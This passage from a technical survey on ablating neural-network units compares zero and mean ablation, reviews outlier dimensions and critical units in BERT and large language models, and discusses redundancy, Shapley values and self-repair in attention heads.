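The most informative result is that GloVe has a single dominant dimension while word2vec has several, in networks of the same design. Growth with depth cannot explain this difference unless the two kinds of vector led to very different weights. Some property of the vectors must matter, either how they encode frequency or the size of their coordinates.

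For most tasks, the retraining experiments rule out the simplest version of the first possibility, that dimension 31 matters because no other dimension has the information. They do not show whether a dimension matters because of its content or its size, since dimension 26 is both linked to frequency and unusually large.

The dropout results leave the question of zero ablation partly open. Importance became more even with dropout although the vectors and the replacement value stayed the same, so the size of the coordinates cannot fully explain the differences in importance. But zero is also a less harmful replacement in a network trained with dropout, as Li and Janson noted. The scores could have evened out because the network used more dimensions, because zeros disrupted it less, or for both reasons.

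The heat maps cannot distinguish between the explanations for the hidden layers. Li and colleagues do not state whether they used dropout in the network behind the part-of-speech grid. If they did not, dropout cannot explain why its hidden units have such even scores. Low scores in those layers could mean that the units share the work, that changes made later in the network are damped, or that most of the units do nothing.

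The most plausible account combines two of the mechanisms. A few large GloVe coordinates encode a useful property, and the first hidden layer spreads that information over many units. Zero ablation probably exaggerates the contrast between those coordinates and the later units. This account explains the difference between GloVe and word2vec without any special assumption about depth, but the published results do not establish it.

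### Experiments that would separate the rest

The single-word tasks are again the best place to start. Two of the most useful checks need no retraining.

One test is to ablate each dimension in two ways, by setting it to zero and by setting it to its mean. If dimension 31 ranks as the most important both times, the network relies on how that dimension's value varies from word to word.

The second check rotates the input space. Let x be the input vector, W the weights into the first hidden layer and Q a random rotation. Then

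Wx = (WQᵀ)(Qx),

so a network that receives Qx and uses the weights WQᵀ gives exactly the same answers as before. Its input coordinates are now mixtures of the old ones. If the concentration disappears, it depended on the property lying along one axis, and neither the depth of the layer nor the network's overall use of the vectors can explain it. Hidden layers do not permit this exact rearrangement, because tanh acts on each unit separately.

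New training runs are needed to separate the effect of a dimension's content from that of its scale. The experimenter subtracts each input dimension's mean, divides by its standard deviation and trains the tagger on the result. This keeps the information but removes any advantage of scale. If dimension 31 still dominates, its content is the better explanation. In further runs, the tagger can learn its own word vectors from random starting values, so that the input dimensions and the hidden units are both learned from the task. Any concentration of importance that remains in the input layer then cannot come from GloVe or word2vec.

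To measure amplification, the experimenter adds a small disturbance to one unit at a time, such as a tenth of that unit's standard deviation, and records the average change in the logits. Comparing the two hidden layers avoids the complications of the word vectors. If disturbances in the first layer change the logits three times as much as those in the second, amplification could explain a roughly threefold difference in small effects on the logits. The difference in importance scores may not be threefold, because the loss does not rise in proportion to the change in the logits.

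Single-unit scores are low both in a layer whose units share a signal and in a layer that contributes little. Replacing every unit's activation in the layer with its mean distinguishes the two cases. In the example with 50 units, this raises the loss by nine times the sum of the single-unit scores. For a layer that contributes little, the loss would barely rise.

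## Checking the layer pattern in other networks

Experiments on other networks can separately test the two claims that Li, Monroe and Jurafsky drew from their heat maps. In image classifiers, as in the word taggers, erasing an early unit tends to do more damage than erasing a late one. But importance is not always spread more evenly among the units in deeper layers. In several large language models, a few units dominate even the last layer.

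### Early and late layers in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues compared single-unit ablations across the layers of three networks: a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 images, and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A residual network adds the output of each group of layers to that group's input, so a signal can bypass the group. In all three networks, ablating units did more damage in early layers than in later ones.

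The result for the CIFAR-10 network is hard to interpret because its layers differ in width. They widen from 64 feature maps at the start to 512 at the end, so one map is 1.6% of the first layer and 0.2% of the last. If the single-map scores added up to 1 nat in every layer, the average score would be 0.016 nats in the first layer and 0.002 in the last, even though every layer mattered equally. Early maps are also larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, and the network halves the height and width of its maps three times, so erasing a map removes about 1,024 numbers in the first layer and about 16 in the last. The ImageNet network also widens, from 256 maps at the output of its first blocks to 2,048 at the output of its last.

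The digit classifier avoids this problem, because both of its hidden layers had 128 units in this experiment. Both layers also learned from the task, so pre-trained word vectors cannot explain the second layer's lower scores, though they might explain the difference between input and hidden layers in the 2016 comparison. This small network is therefore the best evidence of the three that scores are lower in later layers. One possible cause is that disturbances grow with depth, and Morcos and colleagues note that their result fits this explanation.

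They found that a network's reliance on single units varies from one training run to another, though they did not measure how evenly importance was spread within each layer. They trained 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, varying only the starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, and then erased more and more feature maps. The networks' sensitivity to this seemed to jump between distinct levels rather than vary smoothly. Measurements on one trained network are therefore weak evidence about the design in general.

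### What counts as a unit in a transformer

A transformer keeps one vector, the hidden state, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Each layer adds to this vector in two steps. First, attention brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward block processes each position separately.

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) gives the dimensions of one such network, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, a system that describes images and answers questions about them. The language model has 32 layers, a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates, and 11,008 hidden units in each feed-forward block. A hidden unit's activation is the product of two numbers, so setting either to zero erases the unit. A matrix called the down-projection turns the 11,008 activations into 4,096 outputs, which the layer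 adds to the hidden state.

An experimenter can therefore erase a coordinate of the hidden state, a hidden unit or one output of a feed-forward block. Researchers call any of these a "neuron" or a "dimension", but erasing them has different effects. Erasing a block output removes only what that block adds to a coordinate of the hidden state, while erasing the coordinate itself also removes what earlier layers added to it. Every layer has the same number of units of each kind, so differences in layer width do not complicate the comparison as they do in the CIFAR-10 result.

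### Outlier dimensions in the hidden state

Some hidden states have a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest, and erasing these outlier dimensions can do a lot of damage to the network. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied two of them, numbers 308 and 381, in BERT, a 12-layer language model trained to fill in missing words. They zeroed each of the two at the output of every layer.

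BERT's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another was 84.5%. It fell to 81.4% without dimension 308, 73.2% without dimension 381, and 58.4% without both. Removing one or two random coordinates left it at 84.5%. Importance is thus highly concentrated in BERT's hidden state, as it is in the GloVe input. However, Puccetti and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier only if removing it was unusually damaging, so their comparison with random coordinates does not show that every large coordinate is important.

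The BERT outliers resemble dimension 31 of GloVe in other ways. Their values correlate with how often a token appeared in the training text, much more strongly than the values of random coordinates do. BERT can also learn to perform as well as usual without the outliers if researchers remove them before training it on a specific task, according to earlier work that Puccetti and colleagues cite. The outliers' positions are also arbitrary, since a second BERT trained from different starting weights had them at positions 218 and 674.

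In BERT, the damage peaked after the early layers. When Puccetti and colleagues disabled an outlier dimension in one layer at a time, removing dimension 381 did the most damage in layers 4 to 6, where its correlation with token frequency was also strongest. Removing dimension 308 raised the loss on predicting missing words more towards the final layers. Two dimensions of the same hidden state can therefore matter most in different layers, and averaging over all dimensions would hide this.

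The importance of outlier dimensions varies between transformers. In one trained on images, removing the two largest candidate outliers reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 84.9% on a task with 100 classes, but only from 98.6% to 98.5% on a task with ten. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a transformer trained on protein sequences or in one trained on audio. They suggest this is because those models have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens, whereas language models have tens of thousands.

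The last layer of a language model can also have outliers of its own. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layers of eight models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. They looked for coordinates with extreme values on at least half of the inputs, set them all to zero at once and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly.

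| Model | Outlier dimensions in last layer | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy, outliers zeroed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 |
| llama-8b | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 |

Erasing as many random coordinates as there were outliers never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In pythia-12b, the 36 outliers make up only 0.7% of the last layer, but erasing them reduced the number of correct answers by a fifth. This is strong evidence that importance does not always become more even towards the output.

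In most of these models, the outliers favour common tokens such as "the" and "in". In pythia-12b, the 36 outliers contributed about as much as the other 5,084 coordinates combined to the logits of the tokens they favour most. Most of these outliers were not outliers in earlier layers, so they did not simply carry over a large value from the input.

The two studies found different effects from removing the outliers. BERT's predictions shifted toward common tokens, whereas those of most models in the table shifted toward rare ones. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the type of model and from how each group identified outliers. Knowing that a unit is linked to token frequency is therefore not enough to tell whether it pushes predictions toward common or rare tokens.

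The results for opt-13b also show that a unit with large activations is not necessarily important. The model's four outliers were the most extreme of any model's, averaging 29 standard deviations above the mean size of activations in the layer, but erasing them lowered the model's score by only 0.2 points. Macocco and colleagues found that the outliers' contributions to the logits of the favoured token summed to almost zero.

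Some of the lost accuracy may come from setting the units to zero, as with the GloVe dimensions, and neither study's main results include mean ablation.

### A few units that can disable a language model

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for small sets of units that the models could not work without. They added random noise to the input and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They set the highest-ranked unit to zero, then the top two, then the top three and so on, until the model's perplexity rose tenfold. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the mean loss, so a tenfold rise adds 2.3 nats to the loss.

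Three units were enough in six of the models, and the median was five. The number depended little on model size. Three units were enough in both the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 models, while the 32-billion-parameter version needed 45. In three of the largest models, zeroing the critical units also reduced the scores on all seven benchmarks to zero.

The critical units were mostly in the first and last layers, and mostly in the output of the down-projection. Qin and colleagues connect this to earlier work by Mengxia Yu and colleagues on "super weights", single entries in the down-projection matrices that can have a very large effect on a model's performance. Both studies found the weakness in the down-projection, though Yu and colleagues studied individual weights rather than units.

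#### The published totals

Qin and colleagues describe the result for the largest model as three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion, but they do not define what this total includes. The rate they give for Llama-3-8B implies that it has about 226 million neurons. LLaVA's language model, which is only slightly smaller, has 32 × 11,008, or 352,256, hidden units. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) select 5,570 units as the top 0.5% of Llama-3.1-8B, which implies a total of about 1.1 million.

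Qin and colleagues' total is thus about 200 times another group's total for a model of the same size. The number of units they erased is more reliable than the fraction, because it does not depend on the total.

The rise in perplexity of up to 20 orders of magnitude reported in the paper's abstract occurred in Gemma-7B, not in the 72-billion-parameter model whose collapse the abstract describes alongside it. In the 72-billion-parameter model, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.2 to about 22,400, a factor of about 2,200 (7.7 nats), which is still enough to make the model useless.

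#### The effect of using zero

Without its seven critical units, Llama-3.3-70B had a perplexity of almost 4 million. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary, which is at most a few hundred thousand in these models. Lost information therefore cannot account for all of the damage. Setting the units to zero must also have made the model give high probability to wrong tokens, an effect that Li and Janson call spoofing.

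Qin and colleagues also multiplied the critical units' activations by other factors. The table gives the resulting perplexity in two models.

| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B (7 units) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (3 units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 401 |

Multiplying an activation by −1 moves it twice as far from its original value as setting it to zero, but does far less harm in these models. The models seem to depend much more on the activations being large than on their sign. Qin and colleagues interpret the collapse as a loss of information, but their figures suggest that much of the collapse comes from removing a large, fairly constant value.

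Mean ablation would test this, provided the experimenter computes a separate mean for each position in the text. Macocco and colleagues distinguish their outlier dimensions from "massive activations", values about 1,000 times the average that appear only at particular positions or tokens. If the critical units behave like massive activations, an average over all positions would be too small to preserve the large value.

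#### Single-unit scores

Qin and colleagues' main results come from erasing several units together, so they are not importance scores in the sense used here. The researchers also erased the four critical units of Llama-3.2-1B one at a time. Each erasure raised the loss by between 0.01 and 0.03 nats, while erasing all four together raised it by 11.4 nats. Testing units only individually would not have revealed this collapse.

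These single-unit scores are still higher than ordinary units' scores. Erasing ten random hidden units in the same model raised the loss by about 0.0001 nats on average, so even the weakest critical unit had roughly 100 times the effect of those ten combined. The comparison is rough because the critical units are mostly block outputs rather than hidden units, but it suggests that single-unit importance is concentrated too.

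The search method may partly explain why the critical units turned up in the first and last layers. It ranks units by the absolute change in their activations when the input is noisy, which favours units with large activations. Important units with small activations would rank low, and the search would usually stop before it reached them. Finding a critical set in the first and last layers does not show that the middle layers contain no important units, or that a typical unit matters more in the first and last layers.

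#### The same weakness in a vision-language model

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Erasing five hidden units made the model useless on images from all ten of their object categories. On pictures of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to 8,820. Three of these units are in the second of the model's 32 layers and two are in the second-to-last (layers 1 and 30, counting from zero). Erasing four outputs of the down-projection, two in each of the same layers, had a similar effect.

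The effect of erasing units depended heavily on which part of the network they were in. Lu and colleagues had to erase between 17% and 30% of the units in LLaVA's vision encoder, which processes the image, before the model's descriptions stopped matching the pictures. Even then, perplexity rose only a few-fold.

The other model Lu and colleagues tested, InstructBLIP, has a language model with the same feed-forward design, but they had to erase far more units to make it collapse. Depending on the object in the picture, it took between 1,200 and 10,600 hidden units, or between 1,000 and 14,400 block outputs. They conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust.

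That conclusion is uncertain because they ranked LLaVA's units by the size of the activation alone, but InstructBLIP's by that size multiplied by the gradient. A unit can have a small gradient even when removing it would be disastrous. When Qin and colleagues ranked units by gradient, erasing as many as 1,000 did only limited damage, although erasing a few well-chosen units could disable the same models. InstructBLIP may therefore have a much smaller critical set that the gradient ranking missed. Ranking both models' units by activation alone would be a simple way to check.

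### A fragile last layer and task-dependent units

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward block with many smaller networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) erased experts in OLMoE, a 16-layer model with 64 experts per layer, 8 of which are used for each token. An expert contains many hidden units, so erasing one doesn't measure the importance of a single unit, but the comparison between layers is still informative.

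They erased the most heavily weighted of the eight active experts, then the top two, and so on up to seven. In the early and middle layers they tested, erasing seven raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average. In the last layer, erasing two raised it by 0.155 nats, and erasing seven raised it by 0.431. The last layer was at least five times as sensitive as the earlier ones, the reverse of the result in image classifiers.

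One possible reason is that after an early ablation, later layers can still work with the rest of the hidden state, whereas no layers follow the last one. Engmann and colleagues do not settle on a cause. They did not test the five layers just before the last one in this way, so the fragility may build up gradually or appear only at the end. They also ran this experiment only on OLMoE.

A second experiment, in three models, tests more directly how evenly importance is spread. At each of 200 token positions, Engmann and colleagues erased the active expert with the largest routing weight and, separately, the one with the smallest, then compared the effects. In OLMoE's last layer, erasing the expert with the largest weight had the larger effect on average, with a mean difference of 0.23 standard deviations of the differences. They found no reliable difference in OLMoE's earlier layers or in any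 tested layer of the other two models. OLMoE's most heavily weighted experts therefore stand out more in the last layer, but the effect is small and may be specific to this model.

The choice of task is another complication. Onami and colleagues used gradients to rank units in seven language models for tasks in law, mathematics, medicine, everyday physical reasoning and translation. Erasing the top 0.5% of units for a task reduced accuracy on that task to nearly zero in most cases. But erasing up to 100 of the top-ranked units made little difference, and accuracy dropped clearly only when between about 100 and 1,000 were erased.

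This looks very different from a collapse caused by three units, and the ranking method is again a likely reason. Onami and colleagues also looked for units that contribute to the right answer on a particular task, while Qin and colleagues found the same critical units in one model for texts in five languages and on unrelated subjects.

Some earlier work suggested that influential units are concentrated in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers. Onami and colleagues conclude from the distribution of the units they found that this concentration may depend on the format and content of the input. How much the top-ranked units changed with the task varied widely between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, 37% of them were the same for all seven tasks, compared with 6% in Qwen3-8B and none in GPT-OSS-20B.

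In the same study, erasing random units raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a Chinese legal test from 25% to 46%. This probably happened because the erasure changed how often the model answered in the expected format, not because it improved the model's knowledge of Chinese law. Some of the units identified as important for legal reasoning may also mainly affect the format. Measuring the log-likelihood of the correct answer would reduce this problem.

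### Which parts of the pattern recur

In all three image classifiers, erasing a unit in a later layer does less damage, although only the digit classifier gives a fair comparison of single units. This pattern does not hold for transformers in general. BERT's two outlier dimensions matter most in the middle and later layers, and OLMoE's experts matter most in the last layer. Depth alone therefore does not predict which layer is most sensitive.

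Importance is also concentrated in other networks, but not only at the input. A few coordinates dominate BERT's hidden state and the last layers of most of the models that Macocco and colleagues tested. Like the dominant GloVe dimensions, these coordinates have large values. The tanh units in the 2016 taggers could not have had such values, which may be why Li and colleagues saw nothing similar in their hidden layers. If so, the contrast they found depended more on the kind of unit in each layer than on the layer's depth. The outliers in opt-13b show that large values don't always make a unit important, and zero ablation may exaggerate the importance of the outliers that do matter.

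None of these transformer studies erased every unit in every layer one at a time, so they do not give each layer's total importance or effective number of units. An experimenter testing the 2016 pattern in a transformer should calculate both figures separately for hidden units, block outputs and hidden-state coordinates, using both zero and mean ablation on more than one task. An experimenter who uses gradients to choose which units to erase should also erase those with the largest activations, which gradient rankings seem most likely to miss.

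## Erasing units together to detect redundancy and cancellation

The four critical units of Llama-3.2-1B each had a small importance score, yet erasing all four made the model useless. A low score can mean that the network does not use the unit or that other units can do the same job. Erasing the unit together with its possible replacements separates the two cases, because the loss then rises only if the network was using at least one of them.

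### Two units in three arrangements

Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and consider two of its units, A and B. In the first arrangement, neither unit affects the logit for the correct answer. In the second, the logit is 4 if at least one of them is active and 0 if both are erased. In the third, the logit is 2, including +1 from A and −1 from B. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats.

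| Arrangement | Without A | Without B | Sum of the two | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaceable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.675 |
| Opposing | 0.186 | −0.078 | 0.108 | 0 |

The interaction between the units is the last column minus the sum of the single scores. Redundancy makes it positive, because the damage appears only when both units are erased. Cancellation can make it negative, because each opposing unit has a visible effect when erased alone, but the effects disappear when both are erased. Adding up single scores therefore underestimates the importance of a redundant group and can overestimate that of a cancelling one.

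The interaction is also negative when the network needs both units. Amjad and colleagues describe two binary units whose values match for one class and differ for the other. Neither value alone carries any information about the class, so a statistic computed from one unit's activations would make both look unimportant. But erasing either unit, or both, leaves the network guessing and raises its loss by about 0.69 nats, so single-unit ablation correctly identifies both units as important.

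The word "redundancy" sometimes refers to this opposite pattern. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) examines Geneformer, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. Erasing two features from the same biological pathway had 0.74 times the summed effect of erasing each alone, and for three features the ratio was 0.59. The ratios would be above 1 if the features could replace each other. Ratios below 1 mean that the effects overlap, as they do when features act in sequence and erasing one already causes most of the damage.

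### Cumulative curves

In cumulative ablation, the experimenter erases a layer's units one after another without restoring any, and plots the loss or accuracy against the number erased. The experimenter can erase the units in random order, from lowest-ranked to highest, or from highest-ranked to lowest. Random order needs several repetitions to give a reliable baseline.

Amjad and colleagues used such curves to separate unused units from replaceable ones. They trained image classifiers with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and ranked the units of each layer by how much information their activations carried about the class. In the third hidden layer, only about 70 of the 250 units were active. Erasing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, while erasing the other 180, which were unused, had a negligible effect.

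The fourth hidden layer had 500 units, and classification failed completely only after about 250 of the highest-ranked units were erased. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. This layer had many replaceable units, most of which would look unimportant if erased alone.

A cumulative curve shows how many units a layer can lose before performance suffers, but not which units replace which. Its shape also depends on the order in which units are erased. If the curve stays flat for a long stretch when units are erased from the lowest-ranked up, those units may be unused, or the higher-ranked units may be compensating for their loss. Erasing from the highest-ranked down as well helps to distinguish these cases.

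### Pairs, groups and directions

Testing every pair shows directly which units replace each other. In the digit classifier of Meyes and colleagues, erasing a pair often did more damage than the two single erasures combined. But the number of pairs to test grows with the square of the number of units. The 150 units of a one-word tagger form 11,175 pairs, and one layer of 8,960 units forms about 40 million.

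Erasing units in groups takes fewer runs than erasing them individually. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer language model in which some hidden units compute explicit logical operations, such as "A and not B". Erasing these units in one layer at a time produced rises in loss that summed to about 3.5 nats. Erasing them in all layers at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, so the layers must be partly redundant. In a control experiment, erasing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63 nats, which weakens any claim specific to logic units.

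An experimenter can also remove a direction, a weighted combination of a layer's outputs, which removes a feature from every unit that carries part of it. One of Oskin's units distinguished common function words, such as "the", from content words. Erasing the unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats, but removing the corresponding direction did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same length. The network evidently used the feature, although the ratio does not show the absolute size of the damage.

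Large groups create another problem, because removing enough units of any kind will damage a network. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), erasing the 0.5% of units most responsive to grammar in language models reduced performance on a grammar test by 5.34% on average, compared with 0.97% for random units. Erasing the top 5% reduced it by 15.17%, compared with 12.72% for random units, so most of the damage from erasing the larger group had little to do with which units were in it.

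### Shapley values

A Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is a single score that accounts for a unit's interactions with all the others. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* explains it with the example of people sharing an office energy bill, where each should pay according to their contribution and anyone who used no energy should pay nothing.

For a network, the experimenter erases all the units in a random order and records how much the loss rises as each one goes. A unit's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

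φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [L(S and i) − L(S)],

where S runs over every set of units that does not include unit i, L(S) is the loss after erasing S, |S| is the number of units in S and n is the number of units in total. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the units in S go before i.

The replaceable pair can be erased in only two orders. If A is erased first, there is no damage until B is erased, which does 0.675 nats of damage. If B is erased first, the two amounts are swapped. Each unit's Shapley value is its average over the two orders, about 0.34, whereas its single-unit score was 0. For the opposing pair, the Shapley values are +0.13 and −0.13. Shapley values always add up to the damage from erasing every unit, but single-unit scores generally do not.

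Calculating exact Shapley values for 50 units would require measuring the loss for 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) sets of units. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) therefore estimated the values by sampling and developed an algorithm that quickly finds the highest-valued units. Removing the 30 top-ranked filters from Inception-v3, an image classifier, destroyed its accuracy on ImageNet.

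A unit can have a low Shapley value because its contribution is small and independent, or because other units can replace it. If 50 units are interchangeable and any one of them is enough, each unit's share of the 0.675 nats is only 0.0135. The Shapley value also averages over many orders in which most of the network is already erased, so it partly reflects states in which the network never operates.

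### Self-repair and conditional ablation

In language models, later components often compensate for the loss of an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair. For example, when GPT-2-small completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, three attention heads help to write the correct name into the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that erasing these three heads lowered the margin between the logits of the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29.

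Eight backup heads made up most of the difference. Their direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the three main heads were erased. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Both sets of heads would therefore score too low in single ablations, the main heads because the backups compensate for their loss, and the backups because they contribute little while the main heads are intact.

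Conditional co-ablation looks for backups by measuring each component twice, once with the main set S in place and once with S erased. In terms of the loss, the score for a candidate u is

[L(S and u) − L(S)] − [L(u) − L(nothing)].

For the replaceable pair, if A is the main set, erasing B raises the loss by 0.675 nats when A is also erased and by nothing when A is present, so B's score is 0.675. An unused unit scores zero. Gong and colleagues measure how much the model's whole output changes instead of the loss, so their version does not require a correct answer. It needs only two runs per candidate, plus two that all candidates share.

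They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. In that case, no score computed from those measurements can distinguish the two, however precise it is.

In the GPT-2 example, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model and 76% for one based only on measurements after the erasure. Erasing other sets of three heads that did similar damage reduced the 94% to 40%, slightly worse than chance, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace. The evidence from other circuits is weaker, with an average rank correlation of only 0.12 between the score and the amount of repair across twelve further tests. All of these tests used attention heads, and the experimenter has to know the main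 set in advance.

Some components that compensate for an ablation are dormant backups, while others oppose the answer in the intact network and stop doing so when there is less to oppose. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds in a model with 410 million parameters. As the experimenters removed ten heads that retrieve information, one at a time, backup heads contributed more and more, and heads that normally suppress the word about to be predicted almost stopped doing so.

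Ahmad and colleagues argue that this second mechanism, which they call a counterweight, explains self-repair in general. Of the ten heads they tested in GPT-2-small's name circuit, seven responded in proportion to the signal removed, and all seven were counterweights. Single ablation can help distinguish the two kinds, because erasing a counterweight from the intact network improves the prediction, while erasing a dormant backup changes nothing. Gong and colleagues' score may miss a counterweight that only opposes the prediction less, since the size of its effect shrinks. The dose experiments showed that the amount of repair also depends partly on the replacement value.

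### When single scores are smaller than the noise

Units must be erased together when the effect of erasing just one is too small to measure. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) studied four language models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The models solved grade-school mathematics problems by writing out their reasoning before the answer. Two were distilled, meaning they had learned to reason from a larger model's output.

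Computers store activations with limited precision, so even a meaningless change moves the loss slightly. Mishra estimated this noise floor at 0.0001 nats, using a sham perturbation no larger than the rounding error. The median effect of a single hidden unit on the loss for the reasoning text was 0.000024 nats, about a quarter of the noise floor.

Mishra then scored units on two separate halves of the data and correlated the rankings. The correlation was 0.059 for single units, so a typical unit's rank was almost entirely due to chance. It was −0.366 for groups of three, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. Noise is the only sensible explanation for the negative value, which suggests that the smaller correlations are imprecise. The correlation is clearly higher for groups of 100, which is also the group size at which the effects rise above the noise floor.

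#### Does cancellation explain the sign disagreement?

Mishra erased 50 groups of 100 units each and compared each group's effect on the loss with the sum of its members' single effects. The sum was negative for all 50 groups, so erasing any of them would lower the loss if the single effects simply added up. But erasing the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases, and the typical group effect was only about a tenth as large as the sum.

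Mishra attributes this to cancellation as well as redundancy. Redundancy alone would leave the sums near zero, or positive but too small. Cancellation alone does not fit well either, because when single effects are this tiny, the loss is almost linear over the relevant range. Positive and negative contributions should then add up to roughly the group's effect, with the same sign. The units would have to interact in a more complicated way.

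A shared measurement error could also produce this pattern. Each single-unit effect is a difference from the same intact run. If rounding made the intact loss 0.00002 nats too high, every difference would be 0.00002 too low, and the sum over 100 units would be 0.002 too low. The group effect is one difference, so it would be off by only 0.00002. An error of this size is well within the noise floor and could make all 50 sums negative. Subtracting the average effect of many sham perturbations from each single-unit score would test this.

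The measured effects of erasing single units are also somewhat uncertain. Mishra describes the experiment as ablation but lists attribution patching, the gradient shortcut, as the estimator for hidden units. Its correlation with real erasure was 0.65, which failed the study's own check. The results for hidden units also come from only one family of models.

Ranking hidden units by importance can identify an important group, even though the study gives good reason not to trust the rank of a typical unit. Erasing the top 1% of units raised the loss by 0.70 nats, while erasing random groups of up to 10% raised it by no more than 0.085. A purely random ranking could not have produced this difference. The top of the ranking may be informative even if the order of the other units is arbitrary.

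Mishra also tried to find units that matter specifically for reasoning, by subtracting each unit's importance on matched text without reasoning. Erasing the top 1% of units on this measure raised the loss on the reasoning by 0.42 nats, while erasing those with the highest plain importance raised it by 0.70. The subtraction mostly added noise, because both scores were noisy. For attention heads, the reasoning-specific ranking differed from the plain one no more than it differed between halves of the data.

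### Answer tokens that leave nothing to measure

The final answer can be a poor place to measure a unit's importance, because a model usually states its answer in the reasoning and then only has to copy it. In Mishra's four models, the loss on the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036 nats, and it rose by 1.24 to 1.65 nats when Mishra removed the reasoning from the text.

The relative score is misleading here because a rise in loss from 0.00009 to 0.001 gives a score of about 10, even though the answer remains almost certain. The absolute change in loss is too small to rank most components.

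Mishra ranked attention heads by the absolute change that mean ablation caused, then removed the lowest-ranked heads. In the smaller distilled model, removing 40 of the 336 heads halved accuracy when the ranking came from the reasoning tokens. Accuracy was another 27.6 percentage points lower when the ranking came from the answer tokens. This gap between the two rankings was 32.2 points in the other small model. It was 20.5 and −1.1 points in the two larger models, but the margins of error were too wide to tell whether there was any effect.

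Importance also looked extremely concentrated when measured on the answer tokens. One head in each of the two distilled models accounted for about 97% or more of the total, an effective number of at most 1.1. That head also ranked first on the reasoning tokens, so its importance was not just an artefact. Erasing it reduced accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in the smaller model. But in the larger model, erasing a randomly chosen early head reduced accuracy by 45 points, and Mishra draws no conclusion from this preliminary test. Mishra had predicted that the answer-token ranking would be more harmful for models with more concentrated scores, but the results from the four models did not support this.

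Lower loss sometimes came with lower accuracy. In one of the larger models, the ranking from answer tokens gave a lower loss on the reasoning text but also lower accuracy, though the accuracy gap was uncertain. Mishra recommends judging a damaged reasoning model by accuracy, although accuracy is too coarse for scoring single units.

### One community with spare units and one without

Researchers can test small groups of units exhaustively. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used gradients to find groups of hidden units in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influenced the same predictions. They called these groups communities and tested them by setting their units to zero. One community has six units, each in a different layer, and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an".

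Shilov and colleagues measured damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions stay the same and grows as they change. Erasing the six units gave a median divergence of 4.99, while erasing six random units usually changed almost nothing. When they instead kept the six, along with four units that are active on many kinds of text, and erased all the other hidden units in those layers, the divergence was only 0.053.

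They started from this reduced network and tested all 64 subsets of the six units on 100 prompts. The table gives some of the mean divergences.

| Units kept from the community | Divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
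| None | 4.56 |

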